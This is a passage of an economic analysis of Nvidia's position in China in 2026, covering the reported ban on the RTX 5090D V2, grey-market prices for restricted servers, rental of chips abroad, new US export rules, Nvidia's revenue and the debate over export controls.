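If such a server holds eight A100s with 80 GB each, it has 640 GB of memory. The cost per gigabyte then compares with the V2's as follows:

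- A100 server before the rise: about $27,000 ÷ 640 = $43
- A100 server in June: $82,000 ÷ 640 = $128
- RTX 5090D V2 at its launch price: $2,295 ÷ 24 = $96

Memory had been much cheaper on the old server than on the V2, but by June it was a third more expensive. This comparison somewhat favours the V2 because it leaves out the cost of the computer that the cards go in. The V2 had therefore become the better buy for a developer who mainly needed memory for inference, just when customs was reportedly turning it away.

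The ban may have helped raise the A100's price by sending some of these developers to older hardware. It can't have been the main cause, since James links the rise to a crackdown on smuggling and a customs freeze, both of which directly affected data-centre chips.

### Restricted servers in Shenzhen

The grey market is all sales outside the maker's authorised channels, legal or not. In late November, The Washington Post found servers with eight of Nvidia's B300 chips on sale in Huaqiangbei, an electronics market in Shenzhen. The B300 is one of the most powerful Blackwell chips, and the United States doesn't allow its export to China. Vendors wanted $3 million to $3.4 million per server, up from $2 million two months earlier (Shalev, 2026, *Banned Nvidia Chips Are Still on Sale in Shenzhen*). Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution put the American price at $500,000 to $600,000.

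- Lowest ratio: $3.0 million ÷ $0.6 million = 5.0
- Middle of both ranges: $3.2 million ÷ $0.55 million = 5.8
- Highest ratio: $3.4 million ÷ $0.5 million = 6.8

Ferreira (2026), in *Export-banned Nvidia Blackwell B300 servers are openly for sale in China*, reports that Chinese buyers pay five to six times as much per chip as American buyers. The middle prices are $400,000 in China and about $69,000 in the United States.

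Such a large gap means that far fewer B300s reach China than buyers there would take at the American price. Otherwise sellers would undercut each other until the difference covered only their costs and risks. But those costs and risks are part of the price, so a price ratio of almost six doesn't mean that demand is six times supply. These are also asking prices from a few vendors, and a small number of desperate buyers can support a high price. One vendor said that Russians and Iranians had been buying from him for years, so some of the servers sold in Shenzhen don't add to China's computing power.

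Comparing prices with those of the H200, which Washington licenses for China, helps to separate scarcity from legal risk. At the end of October, mainland sellers were asking more than 6 million yuan, nearly $900,000, for a server with eight H200s, or about $7 per unit of total processing performance. By Nvidia's specifications, a B300 scores roughly 54,000 on the same measure, so the Shenzhen price also comes to about $7 per unit. The similar prices suggest that buyers are mainly paying for scarce computing power, because the B300 should cost far more per unit than the H200 if the American ban caused most of the mark-up. The comparison is inexact, since the B300's score counts 4-bit arithmetic, which many training runs can't use.

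Estimates of the number of restricted chips in China vary widely. SemiAnalysis says that more than 1.5 gigawatts' worth of restricted Nvidia chips reached the country, according to AIAIAI.FYI's *SemiAnalysis* (2026). That would be about 800,000 to 1.2 million chips if each chip and its share of the server draw 1.3 to 1.8 kilowatts. The Financial Times estimated that at least $1 billion worth of chips were smuggled in over three months of 2025. At that rate, and at $30,000 to $70,000 each, the total would be perhaps 60,000 to 130,000 chips a year.

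Smuggling may have grown a great deal since 2025, but part of the difference probably comes from how a restricted chip is defined. Chinese companies legally bought large numbers of A800s, H800s and H20s before Washington restricted them. If SemiAnalysis counts these, its figure is a much weaker measure of the grey market.

### Renting chips abroad

Chinese companies can also use Nvidia chips outside China. They send their programs and data over the internet to a data centre in Malaysia, for example, which runs the work and sends back the results. The fund manager Stephen Wu said in China Money Network's *China's AI Ambitions Test US Curbs on Nvidia Chips* (2026) that US controls "restrict where a chip is shipped, not who uses it".

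BIS concluded in 2009 that providing computing capacity through the cloud was not subject to its export rules, and it confirmed that position in 2014, according to the law firm Wiley's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities*.

Renting is also much cheaper than buying in Shenzhen. An eight-chip server that runs for four years provides about 280,000 chip-hours. At the Shenzhen price of $3.2 million, the hardware alone costs $11.40 per chip-hour, compared with $1.96 for a data centre that buys the server at the American price. The data centre can add electricity, staff and a generous profit and still charge far less than $11.40.

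*中国公司使用东南亚算力风险正在抬升* (2026), an article in the Chinese business magazine Caijing, reports that many Chinese AI companies train their models abroad and run them at home. In July Michael Kratsios, a White House adviser, accused the Chinese developer Moonshot AI of training a model on Nvidia's GB300 systems in Thailand.

Nobody has published a reliable total for Chinese rentals, but the growth of data centres in Johor, the Malaysian state next to Singapore, gives a rough idea of the scale. Contracted capacity there grew from under 400 megawatts at the end of 2023 to more than 2.3 gigawatts, according to Structure Research, cited by Caijing. These figures include customers from every country, ordinary computing as well as AI, and probably unfinished buildings.

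The New York Times found in shipping records that Aivres, a Californian server maker owned by China's Inspur, exported at least $5.6 billion worth of technology to Southeast Asia between April 2024 and February 2026. *Nvidia chip export loophole clouds US-China AI summit talks* (Pao, 2026) reports that more than $3 billion of this was computers with Blackwell chips, whose end customers included ByteDance and Alibaba. At $550,000 per server, $3 billion would buy about 5,500 servers with 44,000 chips from this one supplier, more than four times the 10,000 H200s that ByteDance had reportedly received by August.

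### The US statement of 31 May

Two weeks after the reported ban on the V2, BIS addressed a different overseas route, in which a Chinese company's foreign subsidiary buys the chips itself. Its *Guidance Regarding Enforcement of License Requirements for Advanced Computing Items* (2026) states that exporters need a licence to send advanced chips to any company with its headquarters or ultimate parent in China, wherever that company is located.

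BIS had introduced this requirement in November 2023. The confusion began with the AI Diffusion Rule of January 2025, which moved the requirement for the strongest chips into a new worldwide licensing system. When BIS announced in May 2025 that it wouldn't enforce the new system, exporters could reasonably wonder whether the older requirement had lapsed too, and BIS didn't confirm that it still applied until a year later.

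NTD's *US Takes Step to Halt Nvidia AI Chip Shipments to Chinese Firms* (2026) notes that it is unclear how many chips went to Chinese subsidiaries that year. The guidance refers exporters to the procedure for reporting their own violations, which suggests that BIS thought some exporters might have broken the rule.

Under the guidance, "bona fide operators" of data centres could go on using and servicing their existing chips "until further notice". Rosenbaum and Levitt (2026), in *BIS Publishes Guidance Regarding License Requirements for Advanced Computing Items*, point out that BIS did not define such operators or say when further notice might come. A Malaysian company with no Chinese parent could still buy chips and rent them to a Chinese customer.

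### The rule of 16 November

BIS closed much of that gap with a rule announced on 16 November and effective from 19 November. It said the rule was meant to align the treatment of remote access with existing controls on shipping the chips (BIS (2026)). On 12 November, Reuters reported that some Chinese companies were asking overseas data centres to reserve capacity for them before Washington acted, according to Bot Mutiny's *Chinese AI Firms Are Rushing to Rent Nvidia Chips Abroad, Reuters Reports* (2026).

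One of the rule's two main parts requires a licence for any export or transfer of advanced chips, anywhere in the world, if the seller knows that they will go into a data centre that provides "significant" computing power to companies based in China or with a Chinese parent. The threshold is a total processing performance of 12 million, according to *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026), an analysis by the law firm Morrison Foerster.

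- H200: 12,000,000 ÷ 15,832 = about 760 chips, or 95 servers
- B300: 12,000,000 ÷ 54,000 = about 220 chips, or 28 servers

A small company that rents a few servers is well below this limit, unless the data centre's other Chinese customers take the total over it. Developers of large models far exceed it. For comparison, Meta trained Llama 3 on 16,384 H100s, which is almost 22 times as much computing power as the limit.

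The other part requires a licence to ship covered chips to Singapore, Malaysia, Indonesia, Thailand or Brazil, where BIS sees a high risk that the chips will end up in China. American companies that operate data centres there are exempt from this part, according to AsiaOne's *US to curb China's access to AI chips* (2026), a Reuters report.

| | Statement of 31 May | Rule of 16 November |
|---|---|---|
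| Who or what it covers | Chip sales to Chinese-owned companies anywhere | Chips for data centres that serve Chinese customers on a large scale; chip sales to five countries |
| In force | The requirement dates from November 2023 | 19 November 2026 |
| Existing data centres | May continue "until further notice" | Need a licence by 17 February 2027 if they exceed the threshold |
| Goods on the way | Not mentioned | May complete the journey by 21 December 2026 under certain conditions |
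| Main open question | Who counts as a bona fide operator | How BIS will treat data centres that already have their chips |

The law firms' narrower reading of the rule is more reliable than AIAIAI.FYI's, which describes the rule as treating remote access itself as an export. BIS still controls the movement of chips, but the seller now has to consider who will use them. BIS therefore has less power over a data centre that already has its chips. A data centre that continues to serve Chinese customers without a licence after the deadline will "face future export restrictions", which is a serious threat to an operator that plans to expand but less so to others. Morrison Foerster also thinks some of the rule's claims about the legal status of earlier arrangements could be challenged.

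The exemption for systems used by online retailers and social media companies will be hard to police. BIS reasons that these systems don't pose the same threat to national security, but ByteDance and Alibaba run such services and also develop AI models, so they can use the same chips to recommend videos one month and train a model the next. The rule covers later changes of use, but enforcing it depends on someone detecting them.

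BIS applies the threshold to the combined computing power of data centres that are linked to work as one, so whether an owner needs a licence can depend on whether two sites count as linked. BIS is taking comments until 19 January 2027 and could still change these terms.

*US moves to 'close off indirect access' as Nvidia B300s hit resale* (Stan, 2026) reports that sellers quickly offered thousands of B300s intended for data centres with Chinese customers, and that Asian data centres looked for American companies to rent their spare capacity. Rental prices dipped. SemiAnalysis counted $12.58 billion of AI cloud business that customers or providers had delayed or cancelled by early December. Some of this business may resume if BIS grants licences. Cloud contracts also often run for several years, so the total overstates the annual loss of computing power.

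B300s thus became easier to get outside China, while their price in Shenzhen had risen by at least half since September. A rule that kept Chinese customers away from chips abroad would have this effect, but the rule was only about a week old when the Post published its prices. Sellers may have raised prices earlier because of the investigations into smuggling and overseas data centres, which had been under way since the summer.

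SemiAnalysis expects that Chinese developers may now train models at home and run them abroad, the reverse of their earlier practice. A company can spread inference over several smaller data centres much more easily than a training run. In the summer, Beijing decided to allow in limited numbers of H200s for training, which would fit this arrangement, though Nvidia has since stopped shipping them.

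### How much one card could matter

Nvidia doesn't publish how many V2s it sold, so any estimate of the effect of losing the card depends on an assumption about sales. If AI developers had been buying 100,000 a year, those cards would, on paper, have the computing power of 30,000 H200s (100,000 × 4,750 ÷ 15,832) and would cost about $230 million at the launch price. At their rated 575 watts each, they would draw about 58 megawatts, or 4% of the 1.5 gigawatts of restricted chips that SemiAnalysis believes reached China. By SemiAnalysis's count, the business delayed or cancelled after the November rule was worth more than fifty times as much as the cards.

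The true number could be several times higher, but probably not ten times. Chinese technology companies reportedly bought a little over a million Nvidia gaming and workstation GPUs of all models in a year, and the V2 can only have been part of that. Those purchases show that a company could easily replace the V2 with another Nvidia card.

The ban made almost no difference to the training of large models. At its launch price, the V2 cost about $0.48 per unit of total processing performance, while buyers in Shenzhen were quoted around $7 per unit for a B300. Buyers pay about fifteen times as much for the B300 because it has the fast links and memory that training needs and the V2 lacks.

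Small developers and studios had more to lose because they can't spend $3 million on a server. They can still rent a few chips, but some can't send a client's files to a data centre abroad.

The import ban could have a much larger effect if officials extended it to the RTX Pro 5500, a workstation card that ByteDance, Alibaba and Tencent have ordered. Their orders total more than thirty times the number of V2s assumed here.

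## What the ban and the wider closure cost Nvidia

The reported ban on the RTX 5090D V2 probably cost Nvidia less than 0.6% of its revenue. Its exclusion from China's data-centre market has cost far more, at times several billion dollars a quarter. When Huang put Nvidia's share in China at zero, he was referring only to the data-centre market, since Nvidia was still selling graphics cards in the country.

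### An upper bound for the card

Nvidia doesn't publish sales of individual graphics cards. It counts the V2 in its Graphics segment, which covers gaming and workstation GPUs worldwide. In the quarter to 26 July 2026, this segment brought in $7.9 billion, or 8.2% of Nvidia's revenue of $96.2 billion. Sales of a single model in one country can only have been a small part of that.

A tighter limit comes from assuming that AI developers, gamers and studios together bought a million V2s a year, and that Nvidia received the full launch price of $2,295 for each. Chinese technology companies reportedly bought a little over a million Nvidia gaming and workstation GPUs of all models in a year.

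- Revenue per quarter: 1,000,000 × $2,295 ÷ 4 = $574 million
- Share of total revenue: $574 million ÷ $96.2 billion = 0.6%

Both assumptions are deliberately high. The V2 would have made up 7% of Nvidia's worldwide Graphics revenue, which is a lot for a card that costs more than most complete PCs. Nvidia receives much less than the shop price because it sells only the GPU. The rest covers the board and cooler, the board maker's and shop's margins, and China's 13% value-added tax.

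| Case | Cards a year | Nvidia's revenue per card | Revenue per quarter | Share of $96.2 billion |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Low | 100,000 | $1,200 | $30 million | 0.03% |
| Middle | 300,000 | $1,500 | $113 million | 0.1% |
| Upper bound | 1,000,000 | $2,295 | $574 million | 0.6% |
| Upper bound at 2026 US prices | 1,000,000 | $5,000 | $1,250 million | 1.3% |

The last row accounts for the rise in the price of the RTX 5090, which had passed $5,000 in the United States by September. This row almost certainly overstates Nvidia's revenue, since memory makers and dealers received part of that increase.

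Even these figures measure lost V2 sales, not Nvidia's net loss. A gamer who buys an RTX 5080 instead still spends about half the V2's price on an Nvidia card. Nvidia can also use the same chip design in an RTX 5090 or a workstation card and sell it elsewhere. If it can sell every such chip it makes, the ban does it little harm beyond forcing it to redirect supply. It would lose more on GPUs it had already finished and locked for the Chinese market.

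The ban had no visible effect on Nvidia's accounts, although 72 of the 91 days in the July quarter came after the reported listing. Revenue from Edge Computing, the category that includes PCs and workstations, rose from $6.4 billion to $7.2 billion in that quarter. In the next quarter it reached $8.2 billion, 42% more than a year earlier, according to secwatch.observer. Nvidia reported slower consumer PC sales in the July quarter but attributed this to high prices for memory and complete systems. Strong workstation sales more than made up for the slowdown, and they could also have hidden a loss of a few hundred million dollars from the V2.

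Much more revenue would have been at risk if China had blocked all gaming and workstation GPUs, but at the end of July Nvidia could still ship the ones that needed no US licence. Its August filing doesn't mention the V2 ban. This is weak evidence that the ban had ended, because a company of Nvidia's size has little reason to report such a small loss to investors.

### The data-centre record

Nvidia's fiscal year ends in late January, so the table covers fiscal 2026 and the first three quarters of fiscal 2027. Amounts are in billions of dollars, and a dash marks a missing figure.

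| Quarter ended | Total revenue | Data-centre revenue | H20 and licensed Hopper sales to China | Charge for unsold chips |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 27 April 2025 | 44.1 | 39.1 | 4.6, before the licence requirement | 4.5 (H20) |
| 27 July 2025 | 46.7 | 41.1 | None | – |
| 26 October 2025 | 57.0 | 51.2 | About 0.05 | – |
| 25 January 2026 | 68.1 | 62.3 | – | – |
| 26 April 2026 | 81.6 | 75.2 | None | 0.4 (H200), with the next quarter |
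| 26 July 2026 | 96.2 | 89.0 | Under 0.9 | See above |
| 25 October 2026 | 115.8 | 107.6 | 2.4 | – |

Nvidia took the $4.5 billion charge after the US required a licence for the H20 in April 2025. Nvidia had chips in stock and had promised to buy more parts from its suppliers. It no longer expected to sell these, so it recorded their cost as a loss. The charge cut its gross margin, the share of revenue left after product costs, to 60.5%. Without the charge, it would have been about 71%.

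The H200 charge was less than a tenth as large as the H20 charge. Few customers outside China wanted the H20, but Nvidia can sell the H200 in many countries. Nvidia recorded the H200 charge in the first half of fiscal 2027, when Beijing was holding up purchases that Washington had licensed.

Adding these charges to the lost sales would count the cost of the chips twice. Suppose a chip costs Nvidia $4,000 to make and sells for $12,000. Nvidia earns $8,000 if it sells the chip and loses $4,000 if it has to write the chip off. The difference is $12,000, the full price of the lost sale, so that figure already includes the $4,000 charge.

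Nvidia can also recover part of a charge by later selling chips it has written off. Their cost is already in the accounts, so the sale looks unusually profitable. In the first half of fiscal 2027, Nvidia recovered $280 million across all its products through such sales and by settling purchase obligations.

Licences did little to restore the lost business. Game Industry Library (2025) puts H20 revenue under licence at about $50 million by the time of Nvidia's November 2025 filing. Bank of Scotland's *Nvidia ‘delivered the goods and then some’ in bullish Q3 earnings* likewise describes H20 sales as "insignificant". Adding Hopper sales from the two most recent quarters brings the total to at most about $3.3 billion, less than 1% of the $385 billion that Nvidia's data-centre business earned from August 2025 to October 2026.

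Sales of $2.4 billion in the October quarter were therefore a real change, though only about 2% of Nvidia's total revenue. They were less profitable than they look, because Nvidia itself pays the 25% US tariff on licensed H200s. If it declared the chips at their full selling price, the tariff came to $600 million. At Nvidia's usual gross margin of 75%, its gross profit on these sales would have been $1.8 billion before the tariff and $1.2 billion after it.

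### Forecasts that leave China out

On 20 May 2026, five days after the reported ban, Nvidia (2026) forecast revenue of $91.0 billion for the July quarter, "not assuming any Data Center compute revenue from China". It repeated the assumption in August and again in November, when it forecast $130.0 billion for the quarter to January 2027, according to TechPowerUp's *NVIDIA Reports Q3 2026 Earnings of $115.8 Billion* (2026).

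The assumption covers only "compute", which means processors and the systems built around them. It excludes graphics cards. It also excludes networking equipment, which brought in $14.8 billion worldwide in the April quarter. Nvidia could therefore still earn billions of dollars from Chinese customers even if a forecast of zero were exactly right.

Nvidia's revenue in the July quarter was $5.2 billion above its forecast. Hopper shipments to China contributed less than $0.9 billion of this, so the assumption doesn't explain why Nvidia beat its forecast either.

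Nvidia's November forecast had a margin of error of plus or minus 3%, or $3.9 billion. The company could have sold another $2.4 billion worth of chips to China and still finished inside that range. Investors lose little information when Nvidia leaves out a market this small and unpredictable.

### What Nvidia might have sold

Estimates of the sales that Nvidia missed differ mainly because they assume different rules.

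| Estimate | Period | Amount | Basis |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nvidia, May 2025 | April and July quarters, 2025 | $10.5 billion | H20 sales lost to the US licence requirement |
| Bernstein, before April 2025 | 2025 | $23 billion | Sales of 1.5 million H20s |
| Nvidia, August 2025 | October quarter, 2025 | $2 to $5 billion | Possible H20 sales if political obstacles eased |
| Huang, August 2025 | 2025 | $50 billion | Freedom to sell competitive products |

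Bernstein made its estimate before Washington restricted the H20, so the estimate assumes that Nvidia could have kept selling the chip as before. Nvidia had sold $4.6 billion worth of H20s by late April. The remaining $18 billion is a reasonable estimate of what it lost on this chip over the rest of 2025, but the American licence requirement caused the first few months of those losses.

The October quarter of 2025 is a better guide to what Beijing's restrictions cost Nvidia. Washington had begun to license the H20, and Colette Kress, Nvidia's finance chief, said sales could reach $2 billion to $5 billion if political obstacles eased. Nvidia sold about $50 million worth. The shortfall was equal to 3% to 9% of its revenue that quarter, at least five times the upper bound for the V2. Kress blamed both geopolitics and growing competition in China, so Beijing's restrictions may not account for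 the whole shortfall.

Huang's $50 billion estimate is the least useful figure for judging Chinese policy. He assumed that Nvidia could offer products that compete with the best available in China, but Washington did not license Nvidia's full-strength Blackwell chips for sale there. He also expected the market to grow by about 50% a year, to $75 billion in 2026, or about $19 billion a quarter. As chief executive, he had an interest in giving a large number.

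However, Nvidia's history gives a similar result. In August 2023 Kress said that China had usually provided 20% to 25% of data-centre revenue. If the $89.0 billion of data-centre revenue in the July 2026 quarter had been the remaining 75% to 80%, China would have added $22 billion to $30 billion. This estimate is probably too high, because American cloud companies have greatly increased their spending since 2023 and Chinese companies might not have kept pace.

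Orders are another way to estimate demand. Reuters reported in December 2025 that Chinese companies had ordered more than two million H200s for 2026 at about $27,000 each, which would be worth about $54 billion. But buyers who expect a shortage often order more than they need, and an order is easy to cancel if neither government has approved it. The American terms would also have limited shipments to half the computing power that Nvidia sold to American customers.

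All these estimates overstate the loss if Nvidia could sell the same supply elsewhere. In Nvidia's *NVDA Q3 2026 Earnings Call* (2025), Kress said the company could already see half a trillion dollars of revenue from Blackwell and its successor, Rubin, over 2025 and 2026. In August 2026 Nvidia was still reporting supply constraints. When factories and memory makers can't meet demand, a chip made for China takes capacity from one made for another customer, so with China closed Nvidia loses some bargaining power and a source of future growth, but little immediate revenue.

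Nvidia can't, however, turn H200s it had already built into newer chips. At a selling price of $30,000 and a 75% margin, the 500,000 it reportedly held in August would have cost about $7,500 each to make, or $3.75 billion altogether. Nvidia had written off only $0.4 billion, so it apparently expected to sell most of them, in China or elsewhere.

The same sum casts some doubt on the estimate of 500,000. Nvidia's entire stock of finished products was worth $6.9 billion on 26 July, after write-downs. If that estimate is right, H200s made up more than half of this stock, which would be surprising for a company that mainly sells Blackwell systems. Perhaps the chips cost less to make than assumed, or customers or distributors owned many of them.

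### Why revenue by region misleads

Nvidia reported that revenue from customers headquartered in China or Hong Kong rose from $4.0 billion in the July quarter of 2025 to $7.9 billion a year later. A reader could conclude from these figures alone that Nvidia's Chinese business had nearly doubled while Beijing was supposedly shutting the company out.

The half-year figures point the other way. Subtracting the July quarter from each half-year gives the April quarter:

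| Revenue from customers based in China and Hong Kong | 2025 | 2026 | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| April quarter | $9.7 billion | $4.6 billion | −53% |
| July quarter | $4.0 billion | $7.9 billion | +98% |
| Half-year | $13.6 billion | $12.4 billion | −9% |

The July quarter of 2025 is a poor starting point because it was the first full quarter after Washington restricted the H20. Nvidia sold no H20s to China in those three months, so almost any later quarter would look good by comparison.

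A larger problem with the figures is that Nvidia assigns each sale to the country where its direct customer has its headquarters. That customer is often a company that builds servers or graphics cards and sells them on. Sales to a manufacturer based in Hong Kong therefore count as Chinese even if it builds the servers in Mexico for an American cloud company, and sales to a Taiwanese manufacturer count as Taiwanese even if it supplies a data centre in Malaysia that rents its chips to ByteDance.

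Revenue from customers based in Taiwan tripled to $27.0 billion over the same year. Much of this must be for servers that Taiwanese manufacturers build for customers elsewhere. The Chinese figure may also include products meant for use in other countries.

Nvidia doesn't count all V2 sales under China. It counts Colorful's purchases there because Colorful is a Chinese company, but when a Taiwanese board maker buys the same GPU for a card it will sell in Shanghai, the revenue counts under Taiwan. Even a complete halt in V2 sales would therefore show up only partly in the Chinese figure.

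Hopper data-centre shipments to China came to less than $0.9 billion in the July 2026 quarter, so at least $7.0 billion of the $7.9 billion from customers based in China was for something else. It can't plausibly all have been for graphics products. Nvidia's worldwide Graphics revenue was also $7.9 billion, so customers based in China would have had to buy almost nine-tenths of it, and Taiwanese board makers alone probably bought too much for that to be possible. Some of the $7.0 billion must therefore have been for networking equipment or for data-centre products that China-based companies used or resold abroad.

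Nvidia's reported revenue from China depends on how it assigns sales to a location. It originally used the customer's billing address, and on that basis it reported $2.8 billion from China and Hong Kong for the July quarter of 2025. When it switched to the location of the customer's headquarters, the figure for the same quarter became $4.0 billion. Comparing the old figure for 2025 with the new one for 2026 would show growth of more than 180%, much of it due to the change in method.

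Nvidia broke down its total revenue for the October 2026 quarter by type of product. The $2.4 billion of licensed Hopper sales measures its Chinese data-centre business more directly than any headquarters figure for that quarter, because it covers products that Nvidia shipped to China. Without a breakdown by product, a rise in the headquarters figure would not be evidence that China had reopened.

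### The share price around 20 May

Nvidia held its call with analysts at 5 p.m. in New York on 20 May, an hour after the stock market closed and a day after the Financial Times reported the ban. Investors trading on 20 May could react to news of the ban, but were also betting on results due within hours. From the next morning, they were reacting to the results as well.

Those results contained much bigger news than the loss of a graphics card. Revenue rose 85% in a year, and the board approved another $80 billion in share buybacks and raised the quarterly dividend from 1 cent to 25 cents a share. Nvidia also confirmed that it expected no data-centre computing revenue from China, and readers could easily have mistaken this for an effect of the ban.

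The ban's likely effect on Nvidia's share price was too small to detect. Nvidia paid an average of about $209 a share for the stock it bought back between late April and late July. If investors expected Nvidia to lose 0.6% of its revenue permanently and marked the shares down in proportion, the price would fall by about $1.25. The shares often move more than that on a day without important news. Huang's late invitation to Beijing, for example, had moved them by 2.2%.

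Investors would have had some reason to react more strongly if they took the ban as a sign that Beijing would block other graphics cards. An analyst could test for this by comparing Nvidia's shares with those of other chip companies between the newspaper's publication and the market's close on 20 May. But expectations about the results would still affect Nvidia more than the others, so a fall of a few dollars would not show that investors cared about the V2.

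### The loss of developers

Nvidia puts more emphasis on losing business to stronger competitors, though that loss may take years to appear in its accounts. In the August filing, it argued that its exclusion from China had helped competitors build "larger developer and customer ecosystems to challenge us worldwide". Developers write software for the chips they can get, and good software attracts more customers to those chips. Nvidia has long benefited from this with its CUDA software, and now fears Huawei could do the same.

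Open models could spread the effect beyond China. Companies around the world can download and run models from Chinese developers such as DeepSeek. If those developers tune a model for Huawei's chips first, it may run better on them than on Nvidia's, which would give a company in Brazil or Indonesia a reason to consider Huawei. Nvidia lists this among its risks and says that wide use of DeepSeek, Qwen and Kimi models currently creates demand for its products.

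The evidence so far is mixed, since leading Chinese developers still train largely on Nvidia's chips. Nvidia's data-centre revenue more than doubled in the year to October 2026, so any worldwide damage was too small to prevent that growth. Companies also have legal reasons to tell investors about every serious risk, even unlikely ones. Nvidia's warning describes a plausible mechanism for the loss but doesn't establish its size.

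The V2 may matter more for keeping developers on CUDA than for revenue. A student or small studio can learn CUDA on a single card, whereas an H200 usually goes to a company that already employs experienced engineers. But the RTX 5080 also runs CUDA, and Nvidia could still sell it in China. Losing the V2 limits the size of the models these developers can run at home, but it doesn't force them onto another platform.

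Several kinds of data could show whether developers are leaving:

- **Support for new models.** Researchers could record how soon each Chinese open model runs well on Nvidia's and Huawei's chips. If versions for Huawei regularly came first, Nvidia would have lost an important advantage.
- **Active developers.** A fair comparison of Huawei and Nvidia would need the same definition for both, such as people who published code for the platform that month.
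- **Hardware in research papers.** Chinese researchers often state which chips they used. A shift in training would be stronger evidence than a shift in inference, which requires less new software.
- **Sales outside China.** Nvidia's claim is about worldwide competition. If Huawei gained many Chinese developers but few foreign customers, the damage would remain mostly within China.

Nvidia may soon be well placed to collect the first of these. TechPowerUp reports that the company has agreed to buy Hugging Face, the leading website for sharing open AI models. Its download records could show which versions of a model people choose, although many Chinese developers use domestic sites instead.

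It would be harder to work out how much of any shift the Chinese restrictions had caused. Since 2022, American controls have given Chinese developers a reason to prepare to do without Nvidia's chips, and Beijing was promoting domestic chips before that. Researchers could compare companies that received H200s in the summer of 2026 with similar ones that didn't, and see which group moved more of its work to Huawei. But officials chose the recipients, so the groups probably differed from the start.

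If the loss of Chinese developers eventually reduced Nvidia's worldwide data-centre revenue by even 1%, Nvidia would lose about $890 million a quarter at the July 2026 level. That is over 50% more than the upper bound for all sales of the V2.

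## The argument over US export controls

Nvidia warns that its absence from China strengthens its competitors, and this is also its main argument in Washington. Supporters of export controls reply that Chinese AI developers lack computing power more than anything else, so selling them chips reduces the American lead. Since December 2025 the Trump administration has taken a middle position, licensing older chips such as the H200 while withholding the newest.

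### Three positions on selling chips to China

At the Computex trade show in May 2025, Huang called the controls a failure, saying they had given Chinese chip makers energy and government support. The Associated Press' *The Nvidia scandal brings scrutiny of Chinese access to American chip technology* (2026) quotes him as saying on an earnings call that month, "Shielding Chinese chip makers from U.S. competition only strengthens them abroad." He argues that Chinese customers who can buy American chips will come to depend on them, while bans force Chinese suppliers to improve. In July 2025, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick defended sales of the H20 on similar grounds, saying Chinese developers should get "addicted" to American technology.

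This argument depends on three premises:

1. The controls made Chinese chipmaking advance faster than it would have otherwise.
2. Nvidia's sales would take enough business from Huawei to slow it down.
3. Chinese developers who buy Nvidia's chips remain dependent on them, and the United States benefits.

Leaders of both parties on the Senate Banking Committee want tighter controls. At its hearing on 3 December 2026, the Republican chairman, Tim Scott, said, "If advanced chips are going to China, that door must be slammed shut." Elizabeth Warren, the senior Democrat, said she had not met a single American who wanted the Chinese military to use American AI technology against the United States. Both statements are in *Transcript of Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang's Testimony Before the Senate Banking Committee* (Hendrix, 2026).

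Anthropic, the American developer of the Claude models, also supports controls. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, wrote in his January 2026 essay *The Adolescence of Technology* that chips and chipmaking tools are the greatest bottleneck to powerful AI. He compared selling such chips to China with selling nuclear weapons to North Korea. A newer argument, from a Council on Foreign Relations expert cited in EconoTimes' *Nvidia Chip Smuggling Suspicions Spur Call for Tighter US Export Controls* (2026), is that controls would buy time to upgrade encryption.

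The case for controls assumes that a lack of chips holds Chinese developers back more than a lack of talent or money does, that Chinese factories can't soon fill the gap, and that officials can enforce the controls well enough to matter.

The middle position is to sell China only older chips. It requires a chip good enough for Chinese companies to prefer it to Huawei's but too weak to help them catch up with American developers. The H200 is the current test of whether a chip can meet both conditions.

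Companies on both sides have money at stake. Nvidia profits from sales to China, while Anthropic competes with Chinese developers and needs large numbers of AI chips itself. Their predictions are therefore weaker evidence than what Chinese companies and officials have done.

### China's self-reliance policy before the controls

China's drive to make its own chips began before the American controls on AI chips, so the controls didn't create it. The government set up the first phase of the Big Fund in 2014 and published its industrial plan, Made in China 2025, a year later. Huawei announced the Ascend 910 in 2018, four years before the United States restricted Nvidia's A100.

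The export controls made it easier for the Chinese government to find customers for Chinese chips. Nvidia had 95% of the Chinese market, by Huang's count, because companies preferred its products. After Washington cut off the A100 and then its replacement, anyone planning a data centre had to consider that they might lose the next Nvidia chip too. This gave private companies a commercial reason to test Huawei's chips and adapt their software to them.

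The controls on chipmaking machines have had the opposite effect. They hold down the number of chips SMIC makes for Huawei, which already can't meet demand. When a company is selling everything it can make, extra demand mostly raises its prices. Huang's first premise is therefore partly right about demand but wrong about manufacturing, which now limits how many chips China gets.

A government could in principle allow chip sales to China and still block sales of chipmaking equipment. Huang argues only against restricting chips, which is not a reason to relax the rules on equipment.

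Washington allowed sales of the H20 again in July 2025 and approved the H200 that December, but each time Chinese officials discouraged or blocked purchases. This suggests that US export controls were not the main reason for China's policy. David Sacks, then the White House's AI adviser and a supporter of sales, said in December 2025 that China was rejecting the H200 because it wanted independence in semiconductors. Martin Chorzempa of the Peterson Institute for International Economics said a year later that Beijing wants to build its own AI technology, according to EconoTimes' *Nvidia scrutiny shifts US debate toward tighter chip controls* (2026).

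### Would more sales have slowed Huawei?

IDC's figures for the first half of 2026 seem to show Huawei taking over Nvidia's customers. Nvidia's shipments in China fell by about 530,000 chips from a year earlier, while Huawei's rose by about 270,000, roughly half as many.

But if Huawei could sell every chip it made, it would have shipped about as many even if Nvidia had been selling freely. It would have earned less on each one, because customers could have bought from Nvidia instead.

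Lower profits would not necessarily have delayed Huawei's next chip. The company spent about 180 billion yuan on research in 2024, and it can draw on its income from phones and telecoms equipment. Smaller chip makers such as Moore Threads have no such income, so competition from Nvidia might have slowed them considerably unless the government made up the loss.

Nvidia sold the H20 freely in China for most of 2024 and until April 2025. Over roughly the same period, Huawei reportedly doubled the yield of its AI chips. Nvidia's sales didn't stop Huawei from improving its production, although Huawei might have improved faster without them.

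Shares in Moore Threads, MetaX and Cambricon, three smaller Chinese chip makers, rose by nearly 10% on 12 November 2026, as a scandal around Huang increased pressure for tighter export controls. The reason for the rise is unclear. Investors may expect these companies to gain from tighter controls, but *Trump heads to China amid Nvidia scandal* (2026), which reports the rise, suggests that Chinese chip makers could also gain from better access to American technology.

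The second premise is therefore weak in the case of Huawei, the competitor Nvidia worries about most. Nvidia's sales would have reduced Huawei's profits and perhaps its contact with developers, but probably not its output.

### What Chinese developers say they lack

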